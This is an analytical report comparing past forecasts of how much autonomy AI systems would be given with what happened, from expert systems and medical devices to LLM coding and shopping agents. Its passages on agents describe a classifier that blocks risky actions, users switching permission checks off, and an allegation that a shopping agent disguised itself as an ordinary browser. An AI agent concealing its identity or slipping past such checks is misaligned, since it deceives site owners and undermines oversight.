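American Express went further with the Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system for approving card purchases. After years of automating routine cases, the company already had an ordinary computer system that approved most charges and referred doubtful ones, such as unusually large purchases, to human authorizers. The Authorizer's Assistant dealt with these referrals.

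Descriptions of the system's autonomy differ. A Los Angeles Times review of Feigenbaum's *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988) describes a computer that decides within a second whether to approve a purchase. *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kingston, 1989) describes an adviser that recommended granting or declining the charge, cited company policy and supplied polite questions for the authorizer to ask the cardholder by telephone. The company's own account, *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), says the program resolved some referred charges automatically and sent the rest to an authorizer with advice.

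They don't report how many referrals it resolved, but its effect on staffing gives some indication. *AI at AmEx*, in Dr. Dobb's, reports that the Authorizer's Assistant did the work of 700 authorizers, while its sister program, the Credit Assistant, which mostly gave advice, raised productivity by 20%. A 20% gain saves one worker in six, so the company would have needed about 4,200 authorizers for a gain that size to save 700. Unless the company had that many, or its authorizers got far more useful advice than the Credit Assistant gave, the Authorizer's Assistant must have settled a large share of the referrals itself.

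In validation tests, the program handled 96.5% of transactions correctly, compared with 85% for human authorizers, so it made fewer than a quarter as many mistakes. This counts against the Dreyfus brothers if average authorizers were experts, but the program contained the knowledge of experienced authorizers, so it may have been applying good rules more consistently than average staff. Its weaknesses were the kind the brothers would have expected. Kingston notes that it could not use the information in a restaurant's name or make allowances for a cardholder whose wife had just had a premature baby. American Express could tolerate these weaknesses because the program could pass a case to a person.

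Managers could also give the Credit Assistant more authority to resolve cases without an analyst when the number of accounts to review was unexpectedly high. Its autonomy therefore depended on the day's workload as well as on its abilities, and no forecast of the period seems to have allowed for this.

The Authorizer's Assistant lasted much longer than most of the systems Gill traced. Hernandez (2001), in *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, interviewed the company's director in charge of the program, who said that it had run around the clock since late 1988 and still used the original rules. The whole system had grown to about 35,000 rules. The president of the vendor that built it said that five people maintained the core system. He may have understated the number, but a team several times that size would still have been small compared with XCON's.

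### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, medicine's first autonomous diagnostic AI system. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No specialist interprets the photographs. IDx-DR uses trained neural networks, so it has little in common with an expert system except its narrow field.

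*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a trial that recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and obtained complete results for 819. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The 25 people it missed made up about 4% of those it cleared, and it sent 65 people to a specialist unnecessarily. The trial is a better guide to practice than MYCIN's ten written cases because it took place where doctors would use the device and had pass marks fixed in advance.

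In this case, permission to act alone did not lead to wide use. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found 15,097 claims for AI retinopathy tests between January 2021, when the billing code was introduced, and June 2023, or roughly 6,200 a year. Even if the paper's database caught only a tenth of all such tests, the true figure would be about 62,000 a year, for some 30 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes.

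### More radiologists

Hinton's forecast about capability was partly right. In 2020, less than four years after he spoke, McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a Google program had outperformed all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. But this was one task under test conditions, and radiologists do many other tasks. A study at three Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that work and nothing else changed, a hospital would still need 64% of its radiologists.

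The implied forecast about jobs was wrong. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models and employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, found that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year and that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Prices rose about 36% over the same period, so the real increase was closer to 9%. Even so, one would not expect real income to rise in a profession that AI was making redundant.

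Following Hinton's advice would have left the United States with about 4,000 fewer radiologists by the end of 2025, about a tenth of the profession. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a halt to recruitment in 2017 would have reduced the number of new radiologists by roughly 1,000 a year from 2022.

AI can save labour even while employment rises. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to assign each mammogram to one radiologist or two. This cut readings by 44%, and radiologists detected slightly more cancers in the AI-supported group. Radiologists still made the decisions, as the operator did with NAVEX. Hospitals can use such savings to reduce staff or to examine more patients, and demand for scans has been growing.

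Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images within a few years. His forecast thus changed from AI replacing radiologists to AI advising them, or at most sharing the work.

| Forecast | Autonomy expected | What happened | Score |
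|---|---|---|---|
| Zworykin, 1962 | Adviser or more, by 2012 | No central diagnostic computer by then | Wrong |
| Schwartz, 1970 | Near-autonomous in some cases, by 2000 | First autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in 2018, little used | At least 18 years late |
| IRD, 1983 | Adviser, by about 1988 | 17% of doctors used AI to assist diagnosis in early 2026 | At least 38 years late |
| Dreyfus brothers, 1986 | Rule-based programs competent at best | Some matched specialists or beat average staff in narrow tests | Mostly right |
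| Khosla, 2012 | Machines replace 80% of doctors, or of their functions, by 2030 | Not yet due | Open |
| Hinton, 2016 | Better than radiologists by 2021 or 2026, so no need to train more | Better at some tasks; more radiologists | Right in part on capability, wrong on jobs |

The Dreyfus brothers' claim about expertise scores well, but it was a poor guide to how much systems would be allowed to decide alone. The Authorizer's Assistant lacked common sense and still approved charges by itself. To predict that, a forecaster would have needed to know how much American Express would lose from a mistake.

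### Did cheap errors and narrow fields make the difference?

Schwartz and colleagues argued in 1987 that rule-based programs had succeeded outside medicine because they worked in limited fields and their users could tolerate mistakes. They were explaining why the programs were useful, but the same two conditions might also explain which programs people allowed to act alone.

| System | Narrow field? | Tolerable errors? | Highest level reached |
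|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizer's Assistant | Yes | Yes | Autonomous for some charges |
| Campbell Soup's fault-finder for can sterilisers | Yes | Mostly | Adviser |
| Wind-shear warning | Yes | No | Adviser |
| INTERNIST-1 and QMR | No | No | Adviser, then mainly reference source and critic |
| IDx-DR | Yes | Partly | Autonomous |

Three of the five cases fit the 1987 explanation well. The fault-finder from Campbell Soup, another program in the Computer Museum's exhibit, had a narrow field, and a wrong diagnosis would usually have wasted some of a technician's time. But it only gave advice, because someone had to inspect the valve. American Express's program ran inside the payment system, where approving a charge meant changing a record. The 1987 explanation leaves out that a program also needs a way to carry out its decision.

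IDx-DR is harder to explain, because a patient whose case it misses can lose their sight. But retinopathy usually develops slowly, so next year's test may catch what this year's missed, and a specialist will soon correct a false alarm. Whether someone can catch an error in time seems to matter more than how much harm the error would do otherwise. Chest X-rays offer some support for this. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval for software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it calculates a high probability that they are normal. The rest go to people, much as they did with the Authorizer's Assistant.

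These cases are too few to establish a general law, and they come from systems that attracted attention. Institutions also matter independently of errors, as the fate of an automated sedation machine and the first permissions for AI prescribing show. Still, a forecaster in 1987 looking for narrow fields, correctable errors and a direct connection to the system that carries out the decision would have picked card approvals over general diagnosis.

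### How much people leave to LLM agents

Developers of LLM agents can measure autonomy directly from usage records. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, for its software-writing agent Claude Code. Anthropic benefits if customers trust the product it sells, but it also has records that outsiders lack.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

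Anthropic concluded that people give the models less autonomy than they could handle. Part of its evidence was the record for task length in tests, but that record measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measured how long the agent worked, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The longest turns also grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. This is better evidence, because it suggests that users' habits and the product's design also limited autonomy.

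People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the most experienced users may have been unusually confident from their first day. The figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

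The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This resembles how the Authorizer's Assistant referred cases it could not settle, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of requests to take a single action but rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the actions were sensible or that users had stopped reading the requests. The rejected plans show that users were still willing to refuse when they were deciding what the agent should do, rather than whether it could run one command.

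Many users had already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. On August 14 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though large business customers still had to turn it on. In auto mode, a second program examines each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. This one update changed the default from adviser to autonomous system. A program also took over the job of critic, which Schwartz and colleagues had thought easier for computers than planning.

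Anthropic's February study also examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a software tool) by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to make these judgements and could not see whether somebody checked the results later, so the 73% may be too low. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

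These agents fit only half of the 1987 explanation. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and programmers can usually undo a bad change, so the errors are often correctable. But writing software is a much broader field than approving card charges. A model that has learned from text doesn't need someone to write rules for each new task, so people no longer need to limit a program to a narrow field before they let it act.

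The consequences of errors still affect how much individual users let an agent do alone. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When the agent reviews other teams' code for him, Kai switches auto mode off and checks each review himself.

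## Which institutions were expected to resist, and which did

A hospital, a regulator or a computing department can decide for thousands of people how much to leave to a program, while an engineer like Kai decides only for his own work. Writers on medical computing expected resistance from the start. In 1970 Schwartz warned of psychological, organisational, legal, economic and technical problems, and thought that computers could be introduced successfully into medicine only if these were considered in advance.

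Teach and Shortliffe (1981) collected other warnings in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Schwartz had also suggested that doctors saw decision programs as a threat to their jobs and standing. Friedman and Gustafson complained in 1977 that designers built systems that were inconvenient for doctors and did not meet their needs. Glantz questioned in 1978 whether most medical computing was worth its cost. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected on principle, because he thought a machine acting as a clinical consultant would debase a human role.

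That last fear was still common in 1984, when Jason's *Will Computers Dehumanize Medical Care and Education?* discussed it for family doctors. Jason did not expect doctors to refuse computers, and quoted a forecast that their use would grow by 40% a year for three years. He worried that doctors would spend the time they saved on more procedures instead of on their patients.

These warnings mostly lack dates and quantities, so they can't be scored like the spending forecasts. But they give different reasons why doctors would resist. Doctors who mainly feared for their jobs would refuse even a good program, while those who mainly found the programs inconvenient would accept better ones.

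### What doctors said they would accept

Shortliffe, who had developed MYCIN, and Teach put the question to 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members and local doctors who had not signed up. They were 41% of the 149 approached.

The questionnaire described eight uses of computers, from keeping medical records to standing in for doctors in areas with too few. The average physician accepted 5.5 of them. Surgeons accepted 4.4, compared with 6.0 for physicians in fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics. Programs that helped with a doctor's work were more popular than programs that took over part of it.

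The physicians also rated the likelihood of 17 possible effects of consultation programs on a scale from −2 to +2. A negative score means they expected the effect.

| Possible effect | Average score |
|---|---|
| More government control of doctors' practices | −0.26 |
| Patients blame the program for errors | −0.23 |
| Higher cost of care | −0.14 |
| Serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice | 0.32 |
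| Threat to the doctor's self-image | 0.32 |
| Less need for specialists | 0.99 |
| Less efficient use of the doctor's time | 1.05 |

The physicians expected only the first three effects, and their opinions on them varied widely. On average, they did not expect to lose work or standing, which counts against Schwartz's explanation. However, someone who believes no program can replace a specialist has little reason to feel threatened. The survey doesn't show how the same person would react to a program that could.

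The physicians were most confident that the programs would not waste their time. That forecast was poor, because typing in a case took a long time. When asked what a program should be able to do, they cared most that it could explain its advice. They gave much less weight to ease of learning and use, and they did not insist that it never make a wrong diagnosis. MYCIN could already explain its advice, but it had almost no users.

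Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians were less resistant than people commonly thought, and saw no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. This expectation was optimistic, because more than half of their sample had chosen to take a course on the subject and most of the other doctors they approached did not reply. Physicians in private practice, who made up most of the profession, were also less favourable than academics.

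Favourable answers don't guarantee use, but *Why doctors don't use computers* found that attitudes significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital's information system. Practising physicians worried more than students and residents did about how computers would affect their role. This evidence is indirect because the system was not a diagnostic program, but it suggests that Schwartz's psychological costs were real for some doctors.

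### The wall in the computing department

In industry, much of the resistance came from the departments that ran companies' mainframes. Feigenbaum told the pioneers' meeting recorded by the Computer History Museum that vendors had sold mostly to research groups and hit "a giant wall" when they tried to sell beyond them. At Shell, he wanted to move the vendor IntelliCorp's software from the research group into the main business. The computing manager thought he was crazy to ask for Lisp on the company's machine when it had taken so much work to get the chief executive to approve an earlier addition.

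Sources from the time support Feigenbaum's account, though he had an obvious reason to blame the customers. Harmon wrote in Cutter Information Corp.'s newsletter in 1990 that most corporate computing staff were still sceptical and that most of their departments were "only beginning to be won over". The Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put some of the responsibility on the vendors. Corporate computing in 1980 was centrally controlled and devoted to accounting and payroll, and vendors asked managers to reorganise it before they understood how computers were changing.

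The managers' caution was reasonable. Feigenbaum said that a failure could cost a company $100 million in a day and that managers feared for their jobs. Expert systems also needed upkeep, and he put the cost of maintaining XCON at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, or about a tenth of what Digital said it saved. That was an excellent bargain for the company, but less attractive to a computing manager who had to pay for the upkeep while the factory got the savings.

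Brian McCune, who had built systems for the military, told the same meeting that executives wanted their money back within a year, and he doubted that the industry had ever learned to calculate the payback for its clients. A former Teknowledge manager named Brown disagreed and described a program that detected fraud at car dealerships for General Motors' finance company. When his team tested it on the books from a bankruptcy that had cost the client $8 million, they found that it would have caught the problem about a year before the collapse. But Brown conceded that such projects needed people with master's degrees in AI from Stanford, and few computing departments had any.

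The departments' later behaviour suggests that they objected less to rules than to how vendors packaged them. INPUT (1989) ranked buyers' criteria and found that running on a mainframe came first, ahead of technical superiority, while low cost tied for last. Companies bought more once mainframe versions appeared. In the mid-1980s, some Oracle employees at one of Feigenbaum's tutorials told him they could simply put the technology inside their own product. Later, banks and government agencies spent heavily on "business rules", software that applies an organisation's written procedures. Harmon recalled that the suppliers were mostly old expert-system vendors and that Wells Fargo had a team of about 300 working on rules.

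Computing departments delayed expert systems more than they blocked them. Vendors were selling Lisp-based tools by about 1984, and mainframe tools were doing well by 1989, so the delay was roughly five years. Vendors spent some of that time making software improvements they would have had to make anyway.

Sometimes an institution lost years to a technical preference. Another participant at the meeting, Kunze, described a Lisp program that planned military supplies during the 1991 Gulf War. Programmers could fix small pieces of it and carry on, whereas a version in C took two weeks to prepare for another test. He said the government disliked Lisp, demanded a rewrite in C and spent years failing to produce one. Kunze's company had supplied software for the original, so he was not a neutral source.

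### Payment, liability and regulation

In medicine, people in the 1980s worried that a patient might sue a doctor for following a program's bad advice, or for ignoring its good advice. Few if any malpractice cases seem to have depended on a diagnostic program. This is only weak evidence that the fear was mistaken, because the programs had so few users that there was little to sue over. Fear of lawsuits didn't keep the programs off the market, though it may have encouraged vendors to sell them as aids to the doctor.

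Device regulation had even less effect on programs that only gave advice. In a 1987 draft policy, the FDA proposed to leave most such software alone if a competent person could review its output before acting on it. The four diagnostic programs that Berner and colleagues tested were all on sale by 1994.

Payment probably mattered more. American insurers paid doctors for visits and procedures, but not for 15 minutes spent consulting a program. Doctors did not object to machines in general, and Jason observed that those who spent more of their time with technology earned more. IDx-DR had no billing code until almost three years after its authorisation, and few clinics used it even then, so the lack of payment can explain only a few years of the delay.

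Payment, liability and FDA regulation were not decisive for the diagnostic programs of the 1980s and 1990s. Those programs helped so little that most doctors would probably have ignored them even with a fee for using them, legal immunity and FDA approval. Regulators and insurers have more power over a machine that acts on a patient than over a program that only advises a doctor.

### A machine that sedated patients

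SEDASYS, from a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Propofol works and wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient's breathing, so its American label restricted its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. SEDASYS was meant to let a doctor and nurse without that training give propofol safely.

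The doctor's team chose a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. Meanwhile, it monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If oxygen or breathing began to fall, the machine paused the drug and later restarted it at a lower rate. If either became dangerous, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

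According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the agency agreed to an expedited review of Sedasys in April 2008, and in May 2009 its outside advisers voted 8–2 for approval with conditions. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had told the advisers of its concerns. The FDA rejected the machine in 2010 despite the vote, and the company appealed, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. The society supported the rejection. Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists a lack of safety data and limits on the machine's monitoring among the society's concerns.

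The anaesthetists had a financial interest in the outcome, but the company's own trial partly supported them. Patients on SEDASYS had fewer and milder drops in oxygen than patients who received older sedatives. However, the SEDASYS patients slipped into deeper sedation than intended more often. The trial did not compare the machine with an anaesthetist giving propofol, which was the service the machine was supposed to replace.

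European and Canadian regulators approved SEDASYS in May 2010. The FDA approved it in May 2013, five years after promising an expedited review, and required an anaesthesia professional on site for emergencies. It also required one team member to be assigned solely to watching the patient.

The company could try to get the on-site requirement lifted by completing two studies. In the first, with 866 patients, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would keep the requirement in place. The second would follow 7,430 patients to establish that anaesthetists had to rescue no more than one in 1,000. It would fail if there were two rescues, or one caused by poor training. The second study was hard to pass, because even if the true rate were one in 5,000, a study of that size would have two or more rescues about 44% of the time.

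Johnson & Johnson estimated in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) that 15 million Americans were candidates for the procedures. After the approval, the anaesthesiologists' society set up a committee to review the FDA's restrictions and planned to meet the company about supervision and training (Becker's ASC Review, *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*). The machine went on sale in October 2014. Gizmodo Australia reported that four hospitals were using it by mid-2015. The company withdrew it in March 2016.

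Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reported that SEDASYS could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 a procedure to between $150 and $200. The $2,000 is the price with an anaesthetist, but many clinics had a nurse give the older sedatives, and for them the machine was an extra expense. A hospital could easily have an anaesthetist on call in the building, whereas a small clinic would have had to hire one. Anaesthetists also often bill insurers separately, so much of the saving would have gone to the insurer while the hospital paid for the machine.

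There are several explanations for Sedasys's failure. *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* (Becker's ASC Review) reports "tremendous pushback" from anaesthesiologists. *Case study* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics), part of a US government collection of failed innovations, also lists their opposition, along with a design that made the machine a poor investment for most hospitals. A company spokesperson quoted in Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* said the company wanted to concentrate on high-growth products. A month earlier, it had announced about 3,000 job cuts in medical devices.

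Two anaesthetists, Mahmoud and Mason (2018), blamed the product in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*. They pointed out that the machine could reduce the dose by itself but not increase it, that its approval covered only moderate sedation, and that its dosing schedule was too slow for busy clinics. A clinician had to wait three minutes between increases in the dose rate, and an examination of the upper digestive tract often takes less than ten minutes.

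Mahmoud and Mason say that patients and clinicians were more satisfied with SEDASYS than with standard sedation, but also that it failed to satisfy either group. Both statements can be true if the first compares SEDASYS with the older sedatives and the second compares it with deep sedation by an anaesthetist. Patients who had slept through an earlier colonoscopy would not have been impressed by SEDASYS, because it kept them partly awake.

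A recall added to SEDASYS's problems. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* shows that the recall, in the FDA's most serious class, began in May 2015, seven months after the launch, because disinfectants not mentioned in the instructions had damaged the control unit's plastic.

These explanations overlap because, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the company won approval by making the machine unable to raise the dose. If the anaesthetists' lobbying produced the restrictions, the profession was largely responsible for the poor product. But the FDA cited the episodes of deep sedation, the existing drug label and the lack of evidence that the proposed training worked, so it might well have imposed the same conditions without any lobbying. Probably, professional opposition slowed SEDASYS, while the limited product and poor finances made it fail. Sales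 in Europe and Canada, where regulators approved it three years earlier, would help test this conclusion.

Institutions sometimes refuse a product because it is poor, so not every refusal should be called resistance. One way to tell the difference is to see whether people adopt the product once someone fixes the fault they complained about. Computing departments bought rule-based software that ran on their own machines, and doctors who had ignored QMR's generation of programs took up OpenEvidence within two years. In both cases, much of the earlier refusal seems to have been a sound judgment about a poor product. This test can't be applied to the anaesthetists, because nobody sold a version of SEDASYS that had passed the FDA's two studies.

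### Therapists, shops and prescriptions

Institutions have responded to LLM systems in different ways. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law. Its members would lose clients to a cheap and competent AI therapist, but they could also point to chatbots that had encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves. Nevada passed a similar law that year, while Utah allowed mental-health chatbots if they tell users that they are not human and protect users' data.

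The Illinois law stops companies from selling an AI therapist, but people there can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce. The law may therefore push people from products designed for therapy towards ones that were not. Whether it protects them depends on which kind is safer, and the legislature had little evidence about that.

The best-known dispute over agents on other companies' websites is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's rights. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the accounts, but an appeals court soon put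 that order on hold.

This case had slowed agents but not stopped them. Like Shell's computing manager, Amazon controls a system that somebody else's software needs. Its security concern is fair, because a shop that can't recognise an agent can't easily tell it from a thief with a stolen password. But Amazon also has a commercial motive, since people who send an agent don't look at advertisements, and Amazon had its own tool, Buy for Me, which bought goods from other retailers' websites. If Amazon's concern is security, it should be willing to admit agents that identify themselves and meet a published standard.

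In January 2026 Utah announced that it had waived some of its rules so that the company Doctronic could use an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. A renewal cost $4. The programme excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The chief executive of the American Medical Association warned that leaving out physicians carried serious risks, but the state went ahead. On the scale of autonomy used for medical programs, this moved AI from adviser to autonomous system for the narrow task of renewing prescriptions.

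Utah required doctors to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone. If all 250 were correct, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. This is a much looser standard than the FDA set for SEDASYS, which was one rescue in 1,000 patients. The difference makes sense because a pharmacist or doctor can usually catch a bad renewal before it does much harm, while a patient who stops breathing needs help immediately. Still, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 12,000 mistakes in a million renewals, so checking the first 250 isn't enough to show whether the system is safe enough for a whole country.

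## Forecasts of LLM agent deployment and the results so far

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast about LLM agents in his blog post "Reflections" on 6 January 2025. He wrote that the first agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. News reports stated the claim more firmly; NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, for example, replaced "may" with "will".

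The original forecast was almost impossible to refute, because it said only that something "may" happen, and a handful of agents would have been enough to count as the first. Mullins's team would have excluded it from their study for that reason. A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman predicted more specifically that an agent would be like a junior colleague who needed a lot of supervision and was surprisingly bad at some things. He also expected life to go on mostly as before in the short run, which was right about 2025.

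People still disagree about whether agents joined the workforce in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that October that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *The New Yorker* in December that the promised agents had not arrived. But in a survey of companies that summer by the consultancy McKinsey, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents (*The state of AI in 2025*, 2025).

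Much of the disagreement is about which jobs count. A coding agent that reads a request, edits several files and runs the tests fits Altman's description of a junior colleague quite well, and many programmers were using one by the end of 2025. Few bookkeepers or sales managers had anything similar. The claim about companies' output was less accurate. In 2025, only 39% of McKinsey's respondents reported any effect on operating profit from AI of any kind.

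### Business software and cancelled projects

In August 2025, Gartner, a firm that sells research to computing managers, predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for particular tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% (Gartner, 2025). Nobody seems to have published a count that would test the forecast. The forecast is also ambiguous, because Gartner words it as "up to 40%" later in the same release, which a result of 10% would satisfy.

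Two months earlier, Gartner (2025) had forecast much slower adoption, with 33% of business applications including "agentic AI" by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. If the share grew by the same multiple each year, it would be below 6% at the end of 2026 (the geometric mean of 1% and 33% is 5.7%). The August forecast is about seven times that. "Task-specific agents" may be a looser category than "agentic AI", but Gartner doesn't explain the difference in either release, and it quotes the same analyst in both.

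In its August release, Gartner forecast that agents "will drive" about 30% of revenue from business applications by 2035, or more than $450 billion. On 5 September, Gartner revised the release to describe this as a best case that "could" happen. An outcome of $100 billion would therefore contradict the original forecast but be consistent with the revised version.

The result for 2026 will depend heavily on what counts as an agent. In June 2025, Gartner complained that vendors were "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and older automation software as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were genuine. A count based on vendors' labels could easily exceed 40%, while one based on a strict test could be far lower. Both counts would measure what vendors put in their products rather than what customers use. Similarly, sales of the cheap expert-system shell VP-Expert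 far exceeded its use.

Gartner's other well-known forecast is that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. A cancellation rate of 40% would be unremarkable, because expert systems were lost at a similar rate. Gill found that about a third of commercial systems were still thriving after five years. At a steady rate of loss, 42% would have gone in two and a half years, the time between Gartner's forecast and its deadline. Gartner also described most agent projects in 2025 as early experiments, which companies give up more readily than commercial systems.

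That forecast will be hard to score as well, because Gartner did not specify which projects it covers. Many of the projects under way in June 2025 will have ended by the deadline. If the total also includes projects that start in late 2027, the cancellation rate will look lower because those projects will have had little time to fail.

### What McKinsey's respondents expected and reported

The most detailed recent figures come from McKinsey's next survey, which 1,719 people in 97 countries answered between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. It distinguishes organisations that were "scaling" agents in at least one business function from those that were only experimenting or running pilots.

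| Use of agents | Large organisations, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller organisations, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| No use | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

Among large organisations (those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion), the share scaling agents rose by half in a year, but the share using agents at all rose only from 70% to 73%. Most of the growth in scaling therefore came from companies that had already been trying agents out. Both shares hardly changed among smaller organisations.

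A company can count as scaling agents while using them very little. In each business function, such as marketing or human resources, no more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents. A bank that uses agents widely in its computing department and nowhere else counts as scaling them, just as a Fortune 500 company with one expert system counted as an AI user in 1993.

In 2026, 37% of respondents attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. This figure counts organisations with any gain at all, so it would not change if a company that already earned a little from AI then earned ten times as much from agents. But the share of "high performers", which attribute at least 5% of their profit to AI and call its value significant, also stayed at about 6%, so large gains had not become more common either.

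Individual workers were more positive, and 80% of respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. Both results could be accurate, because an employee who finishes a report in two hours instead of four raises the company's profit only if the time saved produces something it can sell or lets it employ fewer people. Costs also offset some of the gains. About one respondent in five said operating costs, including the fees AI companies charge for each piece of text a model processes, had limited their organisation's use of AI.

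The survey also allows an unusually direct test of a forecast, because McKinsey asked respondents in 2025 how AI would change their organisation's total employment over the next year, then asked in 2026 what had happened.

| Effect of AI on employment | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 2.3 |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 0.65 |
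| Increase | 13% | 8% | 1.6 |

Respondents overestimated change in both directions. The two surveys were slightly less than a year apart, so some cuts may have come too late to count, but that could hardly explain a shortfall of more than half. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who took part in both years, so a change in respondents doesn't explain it either. Expectations rose anyway, and 39% of respondents in 2026 expected AI to reduce employment over the following year. If they overestimate by as much as the previous group did, about 17% will report cuts in 2027.

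### Why official figures are so much lower

Government surveys find far less AI use than McKinsey does. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The US Census Bureau estimated that about 10% of American businesses used it that autumn. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 89% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function.

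The official headline figures don't count agents separately, but they set an upper limit on agent use, since a business that uses no AI uses no LLM agents. Eurostat's figure implies that at most a fifth of EU businesses were using agents in 2025. In McKinsey's survey that year, 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with them.

Business size explains much of the difference. In the Census Bureau's figure, a plumbing firm with three employees counts as much as Walmart, whereas 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Eurostat found that about 55% of EU businesses with at least 250 employees used AI. Counting only large businesses closes about half of the gap between 20% and 89%.

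Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. An accountant who used a chatbot to write to clients might reasonably have answered no. When the bureau began asking about use in any business function, the share answering yes jumped from about 10% to about 17% without any sudden change in what businesses were doing.

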